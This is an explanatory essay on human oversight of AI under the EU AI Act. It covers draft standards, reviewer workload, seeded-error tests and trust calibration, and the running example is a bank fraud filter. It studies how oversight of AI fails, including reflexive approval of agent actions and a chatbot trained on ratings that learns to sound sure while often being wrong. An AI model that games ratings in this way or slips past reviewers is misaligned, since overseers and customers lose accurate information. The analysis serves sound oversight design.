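Retrospective review happens after the system has acted, so it suits errors that somebody can still correct. A benefits office that underpays a family can recalculate the amount a week later, although the family may have struggled in the meantime. For a transfer that becomes final in 60 seconds, retrospective review could help the bank improve its filter but not recover the money.

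Alert-triggered intervention suits the 60-second transfer only if the system detects suspicious cases, because without an alert the analyst is not prompted to intervene. Continuous monitoring does not depend on alerts, but it requires the kind of constant attention that Uber's safety driver in Arizona failed to give.

AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a free guide to Article 14 that gives more direct advice. The guide is not legally binding and is meant for companies to use until the harmonised standards are ready (AESIA, 2025). AESIA generally recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many actions to approve. It is wary of "human-on-the-loop" oversight, which it treats as review after the system has acted, because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse.

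One of the guide's two running examples is a smart insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose from the patient's blood readings, and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient fills the pump. This is sensible if the dose changes every few weeks. But if the pump adjusted the dose every five minutes, one patient would need 288 approvals a day, including overnight, and waiting for them could be dangerous.

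### When nobody can act in time

The draft covers cases like the fast insulin pump under the heading "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The transfer would be another such case if it became irreversible after 10 seconds instead of 60, because the analyst would not notice the alert until 20 seconds had passed. More training might cut that by a second or two, but no plausible improvement would bring it under 10 seconds, so a person cannot be the safeguard.

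The system must then hold the transfer automatically. An analyst can decide afterwards whether to release it, taking as long as the hold allows. This moves the analyst from on the loop to in the loop, but it also delays genuine payments. For the insulin pump, an equivalent safeguard might be a maximum dose that the software cannot exceed, with a doctor reviewing the settings periodically.

A human safeguard can also fail when several alerts arrive together, which the draft covers under "Overload and conflict". Suppose the bank gets 20 alerts an hour at random moments, with the original 60-second limit. Each alert takes an analyst 30 seconds to understand and act on, so the work fills only ten minutes of the hour. But the time budget has only ten seconds to spare, so an alert will miss the deadline if it waits longer than that for the analyst to finish another case. This will happen to about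 12 per cent of alerts with one analyst, and to fewer than 1 per cent with two analysts sharing the queue.

These figures are based on the same kind of queueing theory as the call centre calculations, except that each case takes a fixed time. A bank should not judge an analyst's workload by how busy the analyst looks. If alerts doubled to 40 an hour, a lone analyst would still be idle two-thirds of the time but would miss the deadline for about a quarter of the alerts. The draft's heading on reviewing oversight assignments could cover such increases, since an arrangement that worked when the bank installed the system may fail a year later.

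### Ways to step in

An analyst who understands the problem in time also needs a control that works. The draft lists four functions, which follow the wording of Article 14. The table applies their ordinary meanings to Ruth's bank.

| Function | What a person at the bank does | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores the fraud score and judges the payment on other evidence | The score has already influenced the person's view |
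| Override | Replaces the filter's decision to freeze with a decision to release | The person reaches the case after the freeze takes effect |
| Reverse | Lifts a freeze that has already taken effect | Ruth gets her money back after losing the flat |
| Safe state | Takes the filter out of service without creating a new danger | Payments all go through unchecked, or none go through |

The safe state is the hardest part to design. If a bank switches off its fraud filter, it could let every scam through, but if it leaves every payment on hold, it could stop hundreds of house purchases. It might instead fall back on a simple rule and hold only large payments to new recipients, with enough staff to check them. AESIA advises that every high-risk system have a way to deactivate it immediately and a continuity plan for the service it supports.

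AESIA also recommends recording what the system proposed or did and what the person finally decided. The bank could use these records to see how often its analysts depart from the filter's output, and for which kinds of payment.

### Testing for automation bias

The draft standard has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing. If the testing clause is demanding, it could partly address Laux and Ruschemeier's objection that the AI Act requires only awareness, because a provider would have to test whether people follow wrong outputs.

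AESIA describes a way to do this, called a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. With the insulin pump, the system might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor passes by spotting the problem, marking the dose as wrong and entering the right one. In the guide's other example, on public aid, the system proposes an amount that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to correct it.

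The mode must work only in a test environment, because a planted error in a live system could reach a patient. This restriction also makes the test easier than the job, because a doctor who knows that the session is an exercise will probably look harder for mistakes than one who has approved 200 correct doses that week. The deployer should also count the correct outputs that people reject, because otherwise a doctor who rejected every output would pass.

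A separate part of the draft covers remote biometric identification, for which the Act usually requires two people to verify a match. Its headings include technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. For example, software could hide each reviewer's answer until both have decided.

### What the provider hands over

Many oversight measures take place on the deployer's premises, so the provider has to explain them. The draft has headings on training material, help with interpreting outputs, instructions for use and technical documentation. It also has one on "limitations on residual risk" for measures that the deployer carries out. Residual risk is the danger that remains after the provider has made the system as safe as it can. Without a limit, a provider could leave a serious fault in its product and tell the deployer's staff to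 watch for it.

AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare. For example, the deployer should explain whether people act in or on the loop, and the provider should describe how to interrupt the system. But 24 of the 32 documents concern how the system supports the Act's other requirements, such as data governance and cybersecurity, and how staff can monitor them. The list includes a manual for the forced error mode but no record of how many forced errors people caught.

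### Steps or results

The missing record illustrates a general choice in writing standards, between process requirements and outcome requirements. A process requirement tells a company what to do, such as testing for automation bias and documenting the test. An outcome requirement sets a result the company must achieve, such as reviewers catching at least 80 per cent of planted errors while overturning no more than 1 per cent of correct outputs. A company can meet a process requirement without reducing errors, which is also the weakness of the legal tests of human involvement.

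Outcome requirements seem better, but no single target will suit every system. A reviewer who just meets the hypothetical target is 80 times as likely to catch a given error as to overturn a given correct output. If the machine is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, this ratio must exceed 49 by the break-even formula, so the reviewer reduces the number of errors. If the machine is wrong in only 1 per cent, the ratio must exceed 99, and the same reviewer increases the number of errors. A standard would therefore have to base its target on the machine's error rate and the harm each kind of error does.

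The European Commission will use a checklist under which a standard's tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way, which favours measurable results. The Commission told the Ombudsman that, under the same checklist, requirements should concern the product and its design, not a company's competence or resources. But the performance of human reviewers depends heavily on such resources. Under this criterion, a standard could hardly require a bank to hire a second analyst, though it can require an alert to appear within five seconds.

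One compromise would be to require the provider to test the system with people like its intended users and report the results together with the workload. A provider might report that analysts stopped 96 per cent of test transfers in time at 10 alerts an hour and 70 per cent at 40. The requirement would still apply to the product, and a bank that gave its analysts 40 alerts an hour could not easily claim that it had not known the risk.

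### One text for every sector

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a British page for comments, describes the draft as "not specific to any particular sector". The same text would have to cover a recruitment tool, a credit score and an insulin pump. This helps companies that sell to several industries and avoids gaps between sector standards, but it makes precise limits almost impossible. Emergency call centres can adopt a 15-second target because they all do similar work. A general standard can require a provider to set a reaction timeframe, but the right timeframe might be three seconds for one system and three weeks for another.

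Providers will therefore make many of the important choices themselves. Two companies with similar products could follow the same procedure, and one could decide that a person has 20 seconds to react while the other decides on 60. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, which will be difficult to achieve in a standard this general.

The Commission seems to have considered more specific rules. Its January 2025 draft request stated that section 2.5 set requirements for sector-specific text on human oversight, but that section contained only two sentences, and neither mentioned a sector.

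### Paying to read the rules

DIN charges at least €105.20 for the European draft and, according to its *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), at least €74.40 for the international one. These sums are trivial for a bank but may deter a patients' group that wants to see whether a draft concerns it. Some national bodies make access easier during an enquiry. BSI's page has an option to read the draft and comment, and showed four comments. ELOT's *prEN 18286*, on a Greek site, displays text from the draft on quality management.

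People have stronger rights to see a standard once it takes legal effect. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them on request, but argues that this applies only after it has cited them in the Official Journal. The public therefore gains a right to read the text when it is too late to influence that edition. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether the same public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

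### Who writes the standard

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because the questionnaire results are on an internal platform, the membership list omits employers, and the committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part.

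National standards bodies cast the votes, so a count of experts would not settle the matter. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, does not have an expert in each of the 34 countries to influence those bodies. It may give a formal opinion, but in slides for a January 2026 seminar it said this right had "limited teeth" (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). Money also matters, because a volunteer from a charity cannot attend as many meetings as a company's full-time standards specialist. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including its work on AI.

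The Commission argues that industry must play a central role because it has the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It also warns that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. These are good reasons to include engineers, who know how quickly an alert can appear on a screen, but weaker reasons to let their employers decide how much residual risk to leave to a hospital's staff, because those employers save money by leaving more.

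The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews their work. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

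## How a human-in-the-loop service is tested

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the analysts at Ruth's bank catch the fraud filter's mistakes. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to find out. The auditor could use a checklist to record whether the conditions for good oversight are in place, or run an experiment to measure how well the analysts do.

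### Checklists and experiments

A checklist might cover whether overseers have been trained on the system's limits, whether they know about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can check these items quickly from documents and a visit, and companies already audit ordinary software in similar ways. But a bank could meet every item while its analysts approved everything. Langer and colleagues add that someone could always propose a more specific item, such as how long one person may watch a screen. Without concrete standards, an organisation can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

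In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and correct them. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but specialists must design it, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. A software update or a change of staff could also outdate the results. Somebody also has to know the right answers, which is difficult when the question is whether a shortlist is fair.

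An experiment can also test a task that differs from the operator's actual job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist is most misleading when its results look clear, and a bank that ticked every box would never have to run the experiment. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever an error could do serious harm.

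The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Some items are ordinary conditions, such as a job description that says the operator may override the system. Others require data. The institution should measure reaction times and have performance indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and how often people override the system. It should also set a maximum workload for each shift, plant anomalies where this is safe, and examine a fixed share of the decision logs, such as 10 per cent.

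The checklist does not set pass marks, so an institution that measured its error detection rate at 20 per cent could still tick the box. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance tool.

### What each measure can hide

| Measure | What it helps to show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | How much protection the reviewer gives | Errors that never reached the reviewer |
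| Share of correct outputs overturned | How much harm review adds | Whether the harm falls mostly on one group of customers |
| Override rate | Sudden changes in the machine or the reviewers | Whether a low rate means a good machine or an inattentive reviewer |
| Review time | Approvals too quick to be genuine | Distracted reviewers, and rushed cases within a respectable average |
| Agreement between reviewers | Unclear rules | Reviewers who agree because they all follow the machine |
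| Time to acknowledge a handoff | Whether anybody is there | Somebody who has clicked on the alert but not understood it |
| Time to take competent control | Whether a person can act soon enough | Harm that the system does in the meantime |
| Workload per shift | Too few staff | Difficult cases and sudden peaks |
| Resolution for the customer | Whether the service solved the problem | Wrong decisions that please the customer, such as releasing a payment to a scammer |

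The error-rate formula uses both the share of errors caught (d) and the share of correct outputs overturned (f), so a bank that measures only one of them cannot tell whether review helps. The bank also has to count errors across the whole service. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If an analyst catches 90 per cent of the errors in the queue, but the software sends only 30 per cent of its errors there, the service catches 27 per cent of all its errors.

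An average review time can hide cursory reviews. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each of nine cases and 48.5 minutes on the tenth averages five minutes per case. An average can also hide differences in how reviewers treat positive and negative decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate but rejects another with a click. The EDPS therefore recommends sampling both positive and negative decisions.

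Two reviewers can agree often even if neither is thinking about the cases. If each approves 98 per cent of cases at random, they will agree about 96 per cent of the time. Their agreement is more informative if neither has seen the machine's answer or the other reviewer's.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose two banks each have software that makes 10,000 decisions, and reviewers at both banks override 50 of them.

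| | Good machine, attentive reviewer | Poor machine, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 50 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 40 | 40 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer overturns | 10 | 10 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 370 |

The override rate is 0.5 per cent at both banks, but more than 18 times as many errors reach customers of the second. A bank needs an estimate of the machine's error rate to tell the two situations apart. It could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original result. If they find the machine is wrong in 4 per cent of cases and reviewers override only 0.5 per cent, the reviewers can be correcting at most an eighth of its errors.

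A high override rate is easier to interpret than a low one. It may mean that reviewers are too suspicious of the machine, but if their overrides are correct, the machine is performing poorly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly.

### Reflexive approval

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, make this problem more urgent in finance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to describe what an agent may do and how people control it. The paper is a working draft, and its lead author was once the acting head of a US bank regulator. One of its categories covers agents that need a person's approval for every material action, and the next category up covers agents that handle the whole task and ask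 for help when unsure.

To put an agent in the more closely supervised category, a bank would need logs showing that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. An "approve" button alone would not be enough. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent moves into the more autonomous category, whatever the software's settings. This gives the bank a reason to care about the quality of approvals.

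Logs are still imperfect evidence. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described approving actions and sending new prompts without thinking about the content. One had checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Such a person's log might still show a lot of activity. A reviewer who knows that the bank counts rejections could also reject a few proposals at random. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge researchers still need to find out which log patterns indicate careful review. They suggest adding a direct test in which the bank occasionally inserts a wrong proposal and blocks it before it can take effect.

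When an agent asks for help, Hsu and colleagues would measure whether it asked at the right moment, what information it passed on, whether it preserved the work done so far and what happened during the delay. They also separate the time to acknowledge the request from the time to take competent control. If Ruth's chatbot transferred her to an employee who answered in ten seconds but took six minutes to learn about the flat and the deadline, the bank could truthfully report a ten-second response. It would need the second measure to know whether the employee could help someone with five minutes left.

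### A test with 29 planted errors

A seeded test places known errors among real or simulated cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. The aerospace industry uses a version of it to qualify people who inspect metal for cracks. *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution*, an article from the standards organisation ASTM, describes a test with 29 cracks of the same type and size. An inspector who finds all 29 has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that they detect at least 90 per cent of such cracks.

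The same calculation works for errors in a bank's decisions. If a reviewer catches each error with probability p, and the result for one error does not affect the others, then:

chance of catching all 29 = p²⁹

For p = 0.9 this is 0.047, and it is smaller for any lower p, so a reviewer whose true rate is below 90 per cent has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. With only 28 errors, the chance at p = 0.9 would be 5.2 per cent, which is slightly too high. The 95 per cent confidence level describes how rarely the test passes a reviewer who falls short, not the probability that a particular reviewer who passed is good enough.

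For other targets, the bank has to find the smallest number of errors, n, for which the target rate to the power n is below 0.05. Catching six errors out of six is enough to show a detection rate of at least 60 per cent, but showing at least 99 per cent takes 299 out of 299.

A reviewer who catches 28 of 29 errors scores 97 per cent, but the result supports only a claim that the true rate is at least about 85 per cent. ASTM says an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks may try 17 more, because finding 45 out of 46 is also enough to show 90 per cent. With two misses, the requirement rises to 59 out of 61, according to AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an engineering handbook on damage to aircraft. The extra cracks must be new, because repeated attempts at the same crack are not independent, according to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*.

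Offering a second chance makes the test slightly easier to pass. A reviewer with a true detection rate of exactly 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of catching all 29 errors, plus a 2.5 per cent chance of missing one and then catching the next 17. The total is 7.2 per cent, above the intended 5. A bank can avoid this by deciding in advance to plant 46 errors and allow one miss. Good reviewers are also less likely to fail this larger test than a 29-error test with no second chance.

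| Reviewer's true detection rate | Chance of catching 29 out of 29 | Chance of catching at least 45 out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% |
| 98% | 56% | 77% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

Even someone who catches 98 per cent of errors fails the 29-error test almost half the time, so a bank should not treat one failure as proof of incompetence.

The test must also include correct outputs, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything, as Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) warn in NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*. AFGROW recommends at least twice as many sites without cracks as with them, so a test with 29 cracks needs at least 58 sites without. That would be far too few for a bank, because a reviewer who left all 58 correct outputs alone would have shown only that they wrongly overturn fewer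 than about 5 per cent. To show a rate below 1.2 per cent, the break-even point in the earlier example of 10,000 payments, they would have to leave all of 249 correct outputs alone.

All the planted errors in a test should be of one kind, because ASTM's calculation assumes that each error is equally likely to be detected. An analyst might easily spot a wrongly frozen house payment but miss a scam in which the customer has learned what to say. A test that mixed the two could give a detection rate that is wrong for both, so the bank needs a separate test for each kind of error that matters.

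### When the test is easier than the job

Forensic laboratories usually take "open" tests, which analysts can recognise from the packaging and paperwork. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, this may inflate their accuracy. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* includes anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work and recalibrate their instruments for a test. A failure in such a test is more informative than a pass, because an analyst who misses obvious errors when they know they are being tested will probably miss them in routine work too.

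Blind tests come without warning but take more preparation. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory studied how evidence reached each department, then submitted invented cases that looked real. A bank could likewise create a fictitious customer with a plausible payment history, a solicitor and a deadline, as long as it stopped any planted payment before money moved. It should tell analysts that it runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

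Planted errors may also be too easy to catch. The first errors that Litvak planted for AI reviewers were so basic that the models found them at once. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared planted and real errors in a test of automated checks on an AI that answers questions from a database. Some of the checks stopped every planted error of their kind, and the others stopped 70 to 90 per cent, but the system stopped only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the AI had actually produced. A bank could make its test harder by reusing real mistakes revealed by complaints, with the details changed, though this would still leave out mistakes that nobody discovered.

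Airport security has long dealt with both problems. Many airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage, and EU rules require screeners who find too few to retrain. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at one airport to rate 600 such images. The airport's screeners normally detected 88 per cent of the planted threats, but the raters judged that 34 per cent of the images were badly inserted or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have detected some of the threats by noticing that the images were fake.

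Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about software security, proposes a ratio that can reveal such gaps:

ratio = share of the machine's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses

If an analyst misses 10 per cent of planted errors but a recheck finds that they missed 40 per cent of the filter's own errors, the ratio is 4. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. It could also mean that the planted errors were too easy. In either case, the bank should not use the 90 per cent score to predict how many real errors the analyst will catch.

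The frequency of planted errors also affects detection. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports lower detection when targets appear in 2 per cent of images than in 50 per cent. A bank that planted 29 errors in a morning's work would therefore be testing unusually alert analysts. If it planted one error in every 100 payments, an analyst who reviews 80 payments a day would need about 36 working days to see all 29.

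Regularly planting errors can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T present in one real trial out of ten. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 extra trials with targets and feedback, and they did not raise more false alarms. In a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Analysts who regularly meet planted investment scams may therefore get better at finding investment scams but not at finding wrongly frozen house payments.

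### Whether customers' trust is calibrated

None of these tests measures whether customers trust the service as much as it deserves. To find out, a bank needs to know, for each task, how well the service performs, how well customers expect it to perform, and whether they act on its output.

In the earlier example, a chatbot answers questions about balances much better than questions about frozen accounts. Before customers learn whether their answer was right, the bank could ask a random sample of them how many out of 100 such answers they would expect to be correct. Staff could then check the answers against the account records. The results might be as follows.

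| Task | Answers that were correct | Answers customers expected to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | 95% | 80% |
| Frozen accounts | 60% | 75% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The combined figures match exactly, which hides both mismatches. Customers may find it hard to correct these mismatches themselves. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a finding that people thought a model was less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as easy. A mistake about a balance could therefore damage trust more than one about a freeze.

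The bank should then compare what customers do after correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 70 per cent act on a correct answer about a freeze without checking it, and 68 per cent do the same with an incorrect one. These customers can hardly tell good answers from bad, so a general warning would probably make them ignore both more often. Marking the uncertain answers might help them more, as long as the marks were accurate. The bank must not give real customers wrong answers on purpose, but it can study the chatbot's natural mistakes or use volunteers with imaginary accounts.

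The same method can compare a human reviewer's effect on trust with their effect on performance. The bank could give a random half of its customers a more prominent notice that a person reviews frozen payments, while reviewing all customers' payments in the same way. It would measure the reviewer's effect on performance separately, by comparing decisions before and after review. If the notice made customers expect 90 per cent of decisions to be right instead of 75, but review raised the true figure only from 75 to 77 per cent, customers would trust the service far more than it deserved because of the reviewer.

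Satisfaction scores cannot replace these measurements, because customers may like an answer without knowing whether it is right. Jake Moffatt could reasonably have given Air Canada's chatbot a high score on the day it gave him the wrong refund policy. A customer whose bank blocks a payment to a scammer may angrily give it a low score. Scores also depend on politeness, speed and who replies.

Using satisfaction ratings to improve the software can make the ratings even less informative. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that a model trained on readers' preferences can show signs of trustworthiness without the accountability that makes those signs meaningful in a person. People who are confidently wrong eventually lose their reputation. A chatbot trained on customers' ratings might learn to sound sure about frozen accounts while still being wrong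 40 per cent of the time.

### Acting on the results

The bank can use the pattern of missed errors to decide what to change. If analysts catch 85 per cent of planted errors early in a shift but only 55 per cent at the end, the bank needs shorter shifts, more staff or fewer cases for each person. The EDPS also suggests rotating people between tasks and giving them breaks after demanding decisions. The bank should combine results from many analysts before changing the rota, since one person's 29 errors are too few to break down by hour.

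The choice of software affects staffing too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To meet the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For 10,000 cases, that is 960 extra reviews, or 84 hours at 5.25 minutes each. A bank that compared only the systems' accuracy would miss this extra work.

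If analysts miss errors even when they are fresh and have enough time, the interface may be at fault. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested different approval screens for AI agents. Participants approved 55 per cent of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24 per cent with a screen designed to show the consequences of the action. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, and a plain chronological log of the same facts did almost as well. But approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92 to 86 per cent.

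Whether that is a good trade depends on how common unsafe requests are. They made up half the total in the experiment. Based on the reported figures, the new screen would reduce wrong decisions overall only if more than about 16 per cent of requests were unsafe. If 2 per cent were unsafe, 1,000 requests would include 20 unsafe ones, and the screen would stop about six more of them while blocking 57 more legitimate requests. The screen would then be worthwhile only if approving an unsafe request did more than nine times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one.

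Showing people more detail does not always help them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people using a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Designs that drew attention to the steps gave useful context but could also give people a reason to rely on the agent too much. A bank should therefore repeat the seeded test with the new screen before giving the screen to every analyst.

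If better staffing and screens do not work, the bank should limit what the filter may do. It could let the filter hold a payment briefly but not freeze the whole account, or remove the filter's power to stop certain payments. The bank should not blame analysts for individual misses, because an analyst who fears punishment for every missed scam has good reason to stop more genuine payments like Ruth's. EDPS recommends looking to the system for the causes of a failure, and Hsu and colleagues want safeguards against using these tests to punish staff.

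The tests may also show that the machine does better without review. The bank could then let it decide routine cases alone, if the law allows, and move its analysts to cases where they prevent more harm than they cause.

Any of these conclusions can become outdated when the software changes. EDPS says an institution should reassess its oversight after every update. The example profiles from Hsu and colleagues expire after a month, or sooner if anything important changes, which is too soon to finish a realistic 29-error test of each analyst. But 15 analysts who together review 1,200 payments a day would review 2,900 in less than three days, so the bank could check the team's overall detection rate after each update and assess individual analysts over a couple of months.
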